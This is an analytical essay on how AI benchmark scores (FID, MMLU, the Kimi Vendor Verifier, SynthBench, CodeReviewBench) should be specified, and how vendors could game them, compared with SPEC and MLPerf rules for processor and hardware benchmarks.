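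The way images are resized affects FID, because Inception accepts only one size and other images must be resized to fit. If a picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, a program that halves its width by dropping every second column returns solid black or solid white, while one that averages neighbouring columns returns grey. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that careless resizing can change which version of a model looks best, in tests on saved versions of a program that turns horses into zebras and on StyleGAN2 generators trained on only 2,000 faces. The researchers released Clean-FID, a free library that resizes images properly and includes ready-made statistics for common datasets.

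The specification must also name the set of real images used as the reference. When Lee and Kim added generation steps, FID got worse against COCO and better against face portraits. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) links such differences to how tightly the reference images cluster in feature space and how many directions they vary in. Better images tend to improve FID against a tightly clustered set but can worsen it against a spread-out one. The same pattern appeared with DINOv2 features and with a different distance formula, so a specification that uses another network still has to name the reference set.

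A specification also has to identify the feature network by its exact weights. Lee and Kim's test with flickering video showed how much the choice of network matters. Two programs that both use a network called Inception will compute different features if the weights differ.

*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) discloses nearly all of this. It names the scoring library, explains that the library's Inception network is a translation of the one used in earlier work, and lists the source of every set of reference statistics. It also discloses that the FID reported for each final model is the lowest of three, each computed with a different random seed. For one face generator, it reports the score of an earlier version because that version scored slightly better than the final one.

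Taking the lowest of three FID scores lowers the reported FID by 0.85 standard deviations on average, according to the formula for the best of several equal versions. The researchers followed an established practice and treated their own baseline the same way, so their comparison of the new model with that baseline is fair. But comparing their figure with another laboratory's single run slightly favours the new model.

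### Reading a language model's answers

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. Unsloth found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, should get about 68.2%, but incorrect implementations can give 35%. The company attributes the gap to "subtle implementation issues" but doesn't explain how much each one contributes.

A smaller issue is which tokens count as each answer letter. Many scorers compare the probabilities that a model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. Llama's tokenizer has separate tokens for "B" and for "B" with a space before it. Suppose the model gives spaced B a probability of 0.60 and spaced A 0.30, but unspaced B 0.03 and unspaced A 0.05. A scorer that reads only the unspaced letters records A, although B is nearly twice as probable when both forms are counted.

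Counting both kinds of token raised Llama's score from 67.8% to 68.2%. That increase is five times the gap between Unsloth's scores for a compressed 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model (67.07%) and the original (67.15%). The wording of the prompt can differ too. One widely used test program adds "The best answer is" after each question for Llama 3, as the model's original MMLU tests did.

The specification has to cover every system in the comparison. A vendor whose own model scores an unexpectedly low 35% will look for a mistake, but it has much less reason to look for one in a rival's score. The comparison can therefore favor the vendor's product even when the vendor calculated its own score correctly.

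### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes their weights, and other companies charge to host them. In this example, those hosts are the vendors and Moonshot's official service is the reference. Buyers can easily compare the hosts' prices and speeds, but not how faithfully each one runs the model.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users of Kimi K2 Thinking kept reporting odd benchmark scores, many of which the company traced to the wrong sampling settings. These settings include temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. Moonshot began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own service, but further tests still found widespread differences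 between other hosts and the official service.

Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside a later model, Kimi K2.6. The verifier has six tests, and a host must pass all the parameter checks before the other tests begin. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a low score came from a damaged model or from a setting the host ignored.

| Test | Faults it should catch | Official service's score |
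|---|---|---|
| Parameter checks | Ignored or altered sampling settings | Must pass all |
| OCRBench | Broken image handling, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Memory faults and compression damage in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | Reference for the comparison |
| SWE-bench | Failures in complete coding tasks | Not given |

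The official scores come with the temperature, top-p and maximum answer length used. The AIME score averages 32 attempts at a 30-question mathematics exam. Chance alone could give a single attempt a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with at most 0.4 for the average of 32. Running the whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Outsiders can run all of it except the SWE-bench test, which needs a separate secure environment.

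### Tool calls as an agreement score

A tool call is a structured request from a model to another program, such as a search engine. Moonshot had already published a test of these calls, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with the official service's. Let *TP* be the number of requests on which both call a tool, *FP* the number on which only the host does, and *FN* the number on which only the official service does. Then

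$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*F*<sub>1</sub> is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a host can't score well by calling tools only in the clearest cases. For example, Moonshot tested the model K2-0905 running on vLLM, an open-source program for hosting models. vLLM called a tool 1,325 times and the official service 1,274 times. The published percentages imply that both called a tool on the same 1,086 requests. Precision is therefore 82.0% (1,086/1,325), recall 85.2% (1,086/1,274) and *F*<sub>1</sub> 83.6%.

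A perfect copy wouldn't score 100%, because the model's replies are partly random. When Moonshot ran its official service repeatedly, *F*<sub>1</sub> averaged 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. It set the pass marks a little lower, at 80% and 73%. A separate measure, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

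| Host | K2 Thinking: *F*<sub>1</sub> | K2 Thinking: valid format | K2-0905: *F*<sub>1</sub> | K2-0905: valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 73% or more | 100% | 80% or more | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 73% or more | 99.0% | 80% or more | 99.8% |
| DeepInfra | 73% or more | 86.9% | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 73% or more | 84.6% | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% | 80% or more | 100% |
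| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80% or more | 96.7% |
| Groq | Not tested | Not tested | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | Not tested | Not tested | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Eleven of 13 outside deployments passed on *F*<sub>1</sub> for K2 Thinking, and 12 of 14 passed for K2-0905. Chutes narrowly failed with 68.1%, which is only about two points more than a host would score by calling a tool on every request. Chutes called one on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while the official service, which the score uses as its reference, called one on 1,958. Moonshot doesn't publish the always-call baseline of about 66%.

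When K2-0905 ran on Groq, its tool calls all had the right format, but it often differed from the official service in whether it called a tool. A host can force the right format by blocking any token that would break it, which Moonshot recommends. This helps buyers, because a malformed call can't run, but it doesn't make the model better at deciding when to use a tool.

Moonshot sells its own hosted version of Kimi, so it gains when other hosts do badly. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also uses an outside evaluation to promote the company's official service. Publishing the formulas and half of the test requests makes the results easier to trust. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a separate version of the test, uses those 2,000 public requests and the saved official replies. Because the replies are saved, Moonshot cannot change the reference by updating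 its service.

### A bad score from an engineering error

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official results on vLLM. The first run produced 218 valid tool calls, while the official service made more than 1,200. The faults were in the software around the model, but a buyer who saw that result might have suspected the host of secretly using a cheap, heavily compressed copy.

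The largest fault was in the prompt. Kimi needs a marker at the end of the prompt to show where its reply begins. For security reasons, vLLM discarded settings that a model's files hadn't explicitly declared, including the one that added this marker. Without it, the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and Kimi's template then printed the list's code into the prompt. vLLM also rejected some usable calls because the model had labelled them slightly differently.

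After Moonshot's engineers updated the model's files, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 in the published table (the text gives 971). The *F*<sub>1</sub> reached 83.6%, about as high as the official service's agreement with itself. But 318 calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. The official service blocks such calls with extra software that vLLM lacked, and it also relabels old tool calls before passing them to the model. So hosts with the published weights still lacked some of what produced the official scores.

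Even with full records, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a failure. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* sorts failures into faults in the hosting software, the model's behaviour and the connection, but it also has a category for cases that need further inspection. The low score was still accurate for anyone using that setup, because a broken tool call is useless to them whether the host was careless or dishonest.

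### How processor benchmarks restrict special optimisations

Computer makers have dealt with these problems for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit organisation whose members include competing hardware and software companies. SPEC (2026) released its latest processor tests on 5 May 2026, with 52 programs based on real applications such as a Python interpreter and a chess engine. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA have seats on the committee that developed the tests.

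Testers receive the programs as source code and use a compiler to turn them into instructions for their processor. SPEC's rules require a "base" score, for which the tester compiles all the programs in a set with the same options. Testers may add a "peak" score, with options chosen separately for each program. Customers can therefore see how the computer performs with ordinary effort as well as with expert tuning.

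Testers run each program three times and report the median, or run it twice and report the slower time. Reporting the slower of two runs makes the result about 0.56 standard deviations worse on average, whereas reporting the lowest of three FIDs flatters the vendor, because a lower FID is better.

SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", optimisations tuned so narrowly to its tests that they can't reasonably be expected to help other programs. A compiler breaks the rule if it recognises a SPEC program by name, contains parts of SPEC's code, or relies on information that could only have come from the benchmark. An optimisation is acceptable if it speeds up at least one independently written real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with it to the median of ten without. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, SPEC applies looser criteria that need judgement.

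A requirement of one program is easy to meet, because a vendor could search through thousands to find it. But the principle would also work for image generators. A vendor that changed its generator to lower FID would have to show an improvement in a feature space it hadn't trained on.

### SPEC's 2024 decision on Intel results

In February 2024, SPEC added a note to many results obtained with Intel's compiler, saying that the compiler had used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up one test program, an XML converter. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the decision that week, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* puts the number of marked results at more than 2,600. SPEC left the old scores in its database and only refused to publish new ones that used the optimisation, so "invalidates"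 is a little strong.

The effect on the overall score is limited because the affected program is one of ten in its set and the score is their geometric mean. SPEC (2023) lists a marked result for an xFusion server, with a speed ratio of 604 on this program and a geometric mean of 385. If the ratio without the optimisation were a third lower, the overall score would drop by about 4%, to 370.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* likewise estimates a single-digit percentage gain. It compared an affected HPE server with a newer Dell server that used a later compiler, and the Dell was faster on every program except this one. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the machines differed, but the optimisation is the most likely explanation.

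SPEC's note concerns the compiler, so it isn't evidence that xFusion or other server makers knew about the optimisation. A supplier's software can inflate a vendor's published score. SPEC's decision also came late, after Intel had removed the optimisation from a later version of the compiler. The affected versions dated from 2022 and early 2023.

The rules then in force (SPEC, 2020) required optimisations to help programs other than the benchmark, but SPEC admitted that an exact line was sometimes hard to draw. The 1.75% test in the 2026 rules makes the line clearer, though SPEC doesn't mention the Intel case as the reason for it.

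### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf, managed by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. According to AIwire (2025), each test's specification fixes the exact model version, input data, preprocessing and required accuracy. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes the rules for running trained models. In the closed division, vendors must all use an equivalent model and may not retrain it. They may quantize it, but only with calibration data that MLPerf supplies, so they can't choose data to suit the test. In the open division, they may change or retrain the model but must document how they departed from the closed rules, and the results aren't directly comparable.

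MLPerf bans optimisations that depend on knowing the benchmark or its data and wouldn't work in normal use. Reviewers can check for these by changing the random seed that determines the queries or by swapping in another dataset. They also compare a system's speed on repeated and unique queries, because a system that handles repeats much faster is probably storing its answers. In the first round, 14 organisations submitted more than 600 results, and 595 passed the review. MLPerf publishes no overall score, since a buyer who needs translation may not care about image recognition.

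Competitors do much of the reviewing. MLCommons rules from around 2024 give every submitter a representative on the review committee, and members may vote on their own company's entries. Rivals have the knowledge and motive to find faults in each other's work. A two-thirds vote can exclude an entry as deceptive. But the committee's discussions are confidential, so buyers can't find out which results rivals challenged.

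SPEC doesn't employ an independent auditor, and its rules assume that testers are honest, but any member can request the full data file behind a public claim, and the tester must provide it within 10 working days. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) describes a stricter process for phone tests. Auditors install the vendor's software on a factory-reset phone, repeat the test and accept the submitted score if their own is within 5% of it. That margin allows for normal variation, but it could also hide a small exaggeration.

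### The minimum that a published score should state

AI vendors could adopt much of this without setting up a committee. For the three products compared here, a published agreement score should state at least the following:

| What to state | Generated images | Compressed language models | Simulated survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Version, steps and guidance setting | Exact file and hosting software | Model, prompt and temperature |
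| Reference | Image collection and how the scorer prepared it | Original model and test text | Survey, date and weighting |
| Amount of data | Number of images | Number of tokens and length of inputs | Questions, respondents and draws per question |
| Calculation | Network weights, resizing method and code | Direction of the KL divergence, and tokens included | Formula, logarithm base and treatment of refusals |
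| Overlap with the test | Any training on the score or its reference | Calibration text | Human answers used for tuning |
| Selection | Versions and runs tried, and how the vendor chose | The same | The same, plus any questions left out |
| Comparison | Real photographs not in the reference | Rival files of the same size | Random guesses and a second human sample |

The vendor should also state who calculated the score and whether anyone else has repeated it. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a footnote with the benchmark version, division and result number. Anyone who publishes an unreviewed result must also label it as not verified.

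Publishing all of this would let two laboratories calculate exactly the same FID, but a set of faces with misshapen eyes could still score well if it had the right number of bow ties. The Kimi test has a milder version of this problem, because it uses the official service's decisions as the correct answers. A host whose copy of the model made better decisions about when to use a tool would lose points for each decision that differed from the official service's.

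## Can a test with public rules still stop vendors from fitting it?

A complete public specification lets anyone recompute a vendor's score, but it also shows the vendor what to fit. If the reference data are public too, the vendor has the answers. Keeping some questions secret makes copying harder, but then outsiders can't check the whole score. SynthBench, the public scoring scheme for synthetic respondents, publishes its formulas but keeps the human answers to 20% of the questions private.

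### What the five parts reward

The formulas for the five parts of the headline score also show how a vendor could raise each part without simulating people any better.

| Part | Calculation | A way to raise it without better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Match in percentages | One minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence | Copy the published percentages |
| Ranking of options | Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Copy only the order of the options |
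| Response to demographic instructions | Average gain in match when the model gets a group's profile, counting losses as zero | Make the answers without a profile worse |
| Evenness across groups | One minus the groups' standard deviation divided by their mean | Do equally badly for every group |
| Refusals | One minus the average gap between model and human refusal rates | Discard a fixed share of answers |

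The five parts of the score are weighted equally, so a gain of 0.10 on refusals alone adds 0.02 to the total. According to the documentation, strong models score between about 0.82 and 0.85, so 0.02 is two thirds of the width of that range.

The demographic part also prevents a perfect simulator from scoring 1. If the simulator's answers without a profile already match each group at 0.95, adding a profile can improve the match by at most 0.05. The five-part average then can't exceed 0.81, even with perfect scores on the other four parts, which is hard to reconcile with strong models scoring 0.82 to 0.85.

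The leaderboard suggests an explanation. SynthBench's *Not all synthetic surveys are built equal* (2026) lists the first two parts next to each total. Several entries use SynthPanel, a program that makes language models answer as invented people. Its "ensemble" averages three models' answers.

| Entry, May 2026 | Match | Ranking | Published total | Third part needed to give that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
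| SynthPanel ensemble, OpinionsQA | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.835 | None |
| SynthPanel ensemble, SubPOP | 0.871 | 0.795 | 0.833 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpinionsQA | 0.738 | 0.761 | 0.829 | 0.99 |
| SynthPanel with Sonnet 4, OpinionsQA | 0.726 | 0.793 | 0.829 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GlobalOpinionQA | 0.635 | 0.672 | 0.762 | 0.98 |

The ensemble's totals are the averages of the two parts shown. The other totals fit an average of three parts, and the third is probably refusals, since people rarely refuse a survey question and most models don't either. If so, a gain of 0.10 in the refusal score adds a third of that, 0.033, to the total, but a model already at 0.97 has little left to gain.

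### Baselines and the human ceiling

The maintainers publish baseline scores for comparison. Besides the 0.58 for a plain language model, their main table lists about 0.31 for random answers, 0.45 for always picking the most popular human answer and 0.52 for giving every group the national percentages.

The maintainers' own measurements are very different. On OpinionsQA, the main dataset, random answers scored 0.763 and the most popular answer scored 0.715. The best entry on that dataset is only 0.072 above random guessing. The maintainers attribute some of the high random score to its refusal component. In SynthBench's *Research Findings*, plain Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.738, which is below the random baseline on two of the three datasets.

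The human ceiling measures how closely two halves of a survey agree. The maintainers draw two half-size samples from the real percentages, measure the divergence between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The ceiling for OpinionsQA is 0.9995. For demographic subgroups, the median ceiling is 0.9955, but it falls as low as 0.818 for the smallest groups.

The maintainers call this ceiling the theoretical maximum and treat any higher score as a sign of overfitting. But the ceiling covers only the match in percentages, and a perfect simulator could exceed it without overfitting, because only the human halves contain sampling noise. With four options and 100 respondents, the ceiling would be about 0.985, while a perfect simulator would average about 0.996.

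The leaderboard also reports how much a product improves on the plain model, as a share of the distance between the plain model's score and the ceiling. This favours products built on weak models. A product that raises its model's score from 0.70 to 0.80 closes a third of the distance, while one that raises it from 0.82 to 0.83 closes about 6%, even though the second product is better.

### How much copying fits within 0.05

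The maintainers keep some questions private to catch copied results files with little effort and to slow the benchmark's spread into the training data of future models. An entry gets a "verified" badge if its public and private scores differ by no more than 0.05.

Suppose a simulator's true score is 0.80, and its vendor looks up a quarter of the public answers. The public score rises to 0.85, the private score stays at 0.80, and the entry still gets its badge. The simulator's public score has moved from below the range of strong models to the top of it.

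The maintainers also recompute every total from the question-level answers, look for implausibly good matches, and keep a collection of fake submissions that their software must reject. These checks would probably catch a crude copy of the human percentages. A blend would be harder to spot, because moving every answer a tenth of the way towards those percentages cuts the divergence by roughly a fifth without making any answer look perfect.

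A tighter limit would catch more copying but would also flag more honest vendors. Suppose scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15. On the 300-question core set, with 60 private questions, the gap between an honest vendor's two scores has a standard error of about 0.022. On all 1,498 questions it is about 0.010, so a limit of 0.02 would be reasonable. A limit of 0.01 would need about 5,600 questions. SynthBench's *Submit Your Model* accepts runs of only 100 questions, and at that size an honest vendor's gap would exceed 0.05 about 18% of the time. The maintainers use the same 0.05 in a newer check and call it a "starting placeholder" there.

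Some changes that raise public scores should raise private scores as well, and they are real improvements if customers get the same settings. For example, raising the temperature of Gemini Flash Lite from 0.3 to 2.0 added 4.5 points (hundredths), and averaging three models added 5.2 to 7.0. The rules tell vendors to use the default temperature, but reporting the temperature is optional.

### Can a vendor find the private questions?

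The maintainers assign each question to one of the two sets by hashing the dataset's name and the question's label. A hash turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. They chose this method so that every computer produces the same split without a separate file. The rule in an earlier version of SynthBench's documentation used no secret input, so anyone who knew the labels and the cut-off could have worked out the split. The newer version still gives that rule but elsewhere mentions a "salt", an extra input that changes every quarter. If the salt is secret, the published rule isn't enough to work out the split.

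A vendor may be able to identify the private questions without the rule, because the maintainers publish human percentages only for the public ones.

Changing the salt could even make things worse. If each quarter's split is independent of the last, a vendor who saved the old files would know 80% of the private answers after one change and 96% after two, because those questions were public in an earlier quarter.

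The answers are also available elsewhere. OpinionsQA comes from Pew surveys, and another SynthBench dataset, the General Social Survey, is in the public domain. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues assembled the 3,362 questions of SubPOP to train language models to predict survey answers. A developer who trains on SubPOP to do this is using it as intended, but will get an inflated SynthBench score on it.

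The submission rules also suggest that vendors can get the private answers. Vendors run the test on their own computers, and each results file must contain the correct human percentages for its questions. Unless the software treats private questions differently, it must give vendors those answers too. A vendor with all the answers can copy equally from the public and private sets, which keeps the gap between its two scores at zero.

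For two datasets, the maintainers now withhold 25% of the questions from contributors and run published configurations on those questions themselves. This is a much better check because a vendor can't just submit a made-up file, but it can't rule out that the model learned the original survey results in training.

### The maintainers' own product

DataViking-Tech runs the benchmark and also builds SynthPanel. SynthPanel is free, but its developers still gain users and reputation from a high rank. In May 2026 it led all three datasets, with a lead of 0.006 over plain Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpinionsQA. DataViking-Tech chooses the formula, holds the private answers and decides which entries to investigate, yet its *SynthPanel* describes the benchmark as an independent measure of the program.

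The same description advertises a score of 0.90 for the ensemble, and SynthPanel's site places that score "on the current leaderboard", but the April and May leaderboards show 0.835. A difference in the formula could explain part of the gap. The other entries' totals seem to include a refusal score, and the ensemble's total would be about 0.88 if it included a refusal score of 0.97.

None of this is evidence of cheating, and leaving out the refusal part would have hurt the maintainers' own entry. They also seem willing to remove bad results of their own. In April, SynthBench's leaderboard had SynthPanel with Sonnet 4 in first place on GlobalOpinionQA, with a ranking score of exactly 0.500, the score for answers with no relation to the human order. The entry was gone by May, possibly because the maintainers have a filter for runs in which failed requests produced perfectly even percentages.

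Outsiders who want to check the scores are told to install a package called "synthbench", but the Python package index has listed that name as an unrelated library for generating artificial datasets.

### What repeated scores give away

Vendors who can keep submitting can gradually fit a private test even if its questions stay secret. SynthBench publishes private scores to several decimal places. If one private answer improves by 0.3, the average over 300 private questions rises by 0.001, so a vendor could change one answer at a time and check the third decimal. Submissions are public, so hundreds of nearly identical ones would stand out, but developers also fit the test, more slowly, when they keep whichever changes raise the score. Private testing on Chatbot Arena gives developers similar feedback.

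*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, describes how a contestant can deliberately exploit repeated scoring. Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits 400 sets of random answers, flips every answer in each set that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote across the 400 sets. After the flips, the sets average about 51.3% on the hidden questions, but the majority vote scores about 69%, though it would still get about 50% on new questions.

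Their remedy, the Ladder algorithm, publishes a new result only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. Let *e<sub>t</sub>* be the error rate of submission *t* on the hidden questions, *R<sub>t</sub>* the published error rate and *η* the margin. Then

$$R_t=\begin{cases}e_t\ \text{rounded to the nearest multiple of }\eta & \text{if } e_t<R_{t-1}-\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

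With a margin of 0.05, a contestant who starts at 50% must score above 55% to see any change. A random set does this less than once in a thousand attempts, so the contestant would usually learn nothing from the 400 submissions.

The published error rate can fall only about 1/*η* times before it reaches zero, and every other submission gets the same uninformative reply. Blum and Hardt use this to limit how much a contestant can learn. After *k* submissions on *n* hidden questions, the published figure is, with high probability, within a constant multiple of

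$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true error rate of the best submission so far, if the owner chooses the margin well. The guarantee holds even if the contestant designs each submission in response to all the earlier results.

However, the rule requires that the hidden questions be independent random draws from the population of questions that matters, that the score be an average of bounded errors on single questions, and that nothing leak except through the published results. The evenness part of SynthBench's score isn't such an average, and questions from the same survey aren't independent. Contestants who can open several accounts, each with its own record, can also learn more than the rule is meant to allow.

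For 300 hidden questions and 100 submissions, the formula gives an error bound of 0.33 before multiplying by the constant, which is far too loose to separate products that are 0.01 apart. But the bound barely grows with the number of submissions, reaching only 0.37 for 10,000. Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder on real competition entries, where it worked well, and designed a version that sets the margin automatically. In every version, small real improvements go unreported. The Ladder also can't help when a vendor already has the answers, because the vendor can get a top score with one submission.

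### CodeReviewBench and the evidence of real use

A test can do without a fixed answer key. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scores AI code-review tools by comparing their suggestions with the fixes programmers then make. Every day, its software collects pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A language model lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the programmer then fixed, and matches the two. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, recall is the share of fixes that the tool had suggested, and the headline score is their *F*<sub>1</sub>, as in Moonshot's tool-call test.

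The researchers have judged more than 500,000 pull requests this way. Vendors can't memorise future pull requests, but the judge's instructions are public, so a vendor can run the same judge privately and adjust its tool's comments until they score well. Zhang and colleagues list five ways to game the benchmark and a defence against each.

| Way to game it | Main defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
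| Deploy the tool where people accept everything | At most 50 pull requests per author, project and tool; optional filters for team projects | The team filters are off by default |
| Write comments that the judge matches easily | Human checks, three judge models and a second matching method | These checks used tools as they were, not tools built to fool the judge |
| Flood programmers with trivial suggestions | Ignored suggestions lower precision | Programmers may accept trivial suggestions |
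| Set up projects that ignore a rival's advice | The same cap, team filter and monitoring for odd patterns | Small tools have few real pull requests |
| Improve the tool only while the test runs | Continuous testing and automatic detection of sudden changes | A vendor could still change the tool very gradually |

The defence against flooding depends on how programmers react. Suppose a tool makes 10 suggestions and the programmer makes 12 fixes, 6 of which the tool suggested. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.50 and *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.55. The vendor then adds 10 trivial suggestions. If the programmer accepts 2 of them, *F*<sub>1</sub> falls to 0.47, as the researchers expect. If the programmer accepts 9, it rises to 0.73. The judge is told to skip most changes that affect only formatting, so the added suggestions would have to be slightly more substantial, such as requests for missing documentation.

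Sabotage is impractical against GitHub's Copilot, which had about 143,000 pull requests in 70,000 projects. It looks easier against a tool with only 2,000 pull requests, the minimum for inclusion in the main results. About 41% of all pull requests pass the default filters, so that tool would have around 820 left. Ten fake accounts could add 500 more in which someone commits code but ignores the tool's advice. That would lower a precision of 0.60 to about 0.37, unless the monitoring caught it.

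Some evidence suggests that vendors could train for this score. The researchers trained a small open model on suggestions that programmers had accepted or ignored, and its *F*<sub>1</sub> on 60 new pull requests rose from 0.530 to 0.563. When they swapped the accepted and ignored labels in the last stage of training, the score was 0.502. The margins of error are wide, and the researchers present the result as a use for their data. Training this way would improve a vendor's tool only to the extent that programmers accept suggestions because they are good.

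The benchmark's precision scores often seem to agree with expert judgement. Experts who didn't know how programmers had responded judged 150 comments, and across 11 tools the share they found accurate had a rank correlation of 0.69 with precision. The benchmark's precision rankings also agreed fairly well with those from a fixed set of 50 pull requests that experts had labelled, but its *F*<sub>1</sub> rankings did not (correlation −0.05). Zhang and colleagues had predicted that recall on the benchmark wouldn't match recall on the expert-labelled set, because programmers and outside experts disagree about which problems need fixing. The benchmark ranks tools by *F*<sub>1</sub> by default, but precision is the better guide for a buyer who cares about expert judgement.

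Here too, some of the researchers have a stake in the results. Most of them work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for Greptile and Augment, which sell tools it scores. They disclose this. Greptile comes second on precision but isn't in the top five on *F*<sub>1</sub>.

### Choosing between the defences

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs | Whom the reader must trust |
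|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Copying published answers, while the secret lasts | Outsiders can't recompute the score | The owner and everyone who has seen the questions |
| Renewed questions | Training on the answers in advance | New questions and reference answers for every round | The owner, until it publishes the round |
| Outside testing | Invented results and choosing the best run | Staff, computing and access to the product | The tester and whoever pays it |
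| Measures from real use | Memorising a fixed answer key | Large amounts of noisy data and no controlled comparison | The users' judgement and the method that interprets it |

Outside testers often keep their questions hidden. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes how Scale AI launched leaderboards and tested 11 models itself. Vendors therefore couldn't submit a faked file, but Scale AI also helps companies prepare training data, so readers had to trust that it kept this commercial work separate from the tests. An outside tester also needs to know that it is testing the same version of the product that customers get.

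Adding new questions protects a benchmark score only if the owner reports results on them separately. SciConBench, which tests whether AI agents can reach the conclusions that experts drew from scientific studies, adds questions every month and tracks them alongside a fixed core set. It grew from about 9,110 questions at launch to 9,190 in August 2026. The 80 or so new questions would barely change a combined average. A score on those questions alone would be imprecise, with a standard error of 5.6 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right.

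A test's owner can recover some reproducibility by keeping the questions secret only until a round ends. Before the round, the owner publishes a hash computed from the questions, the answers and a long random code. Afterwards it releases all three, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nothing changed. Outsiders can then check every score, although the owner can't use those questions again.

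Vendors of synthetic respondents can be tested before the answers exist. A polling company could publish its next questionnaire and the full scoring rules, then collect the vendors' predictions before it interviews anyone. The main expense is a real survey, which many pollsters are running anyway. With 50 new questions and the same standard deviation of 0.15 per question, each vendor's score would have a standard error of about 0.02. That error is too large to rank most of the products on SynthBench's leaderboard, but the test would still prevent vendors from looking up the answers.
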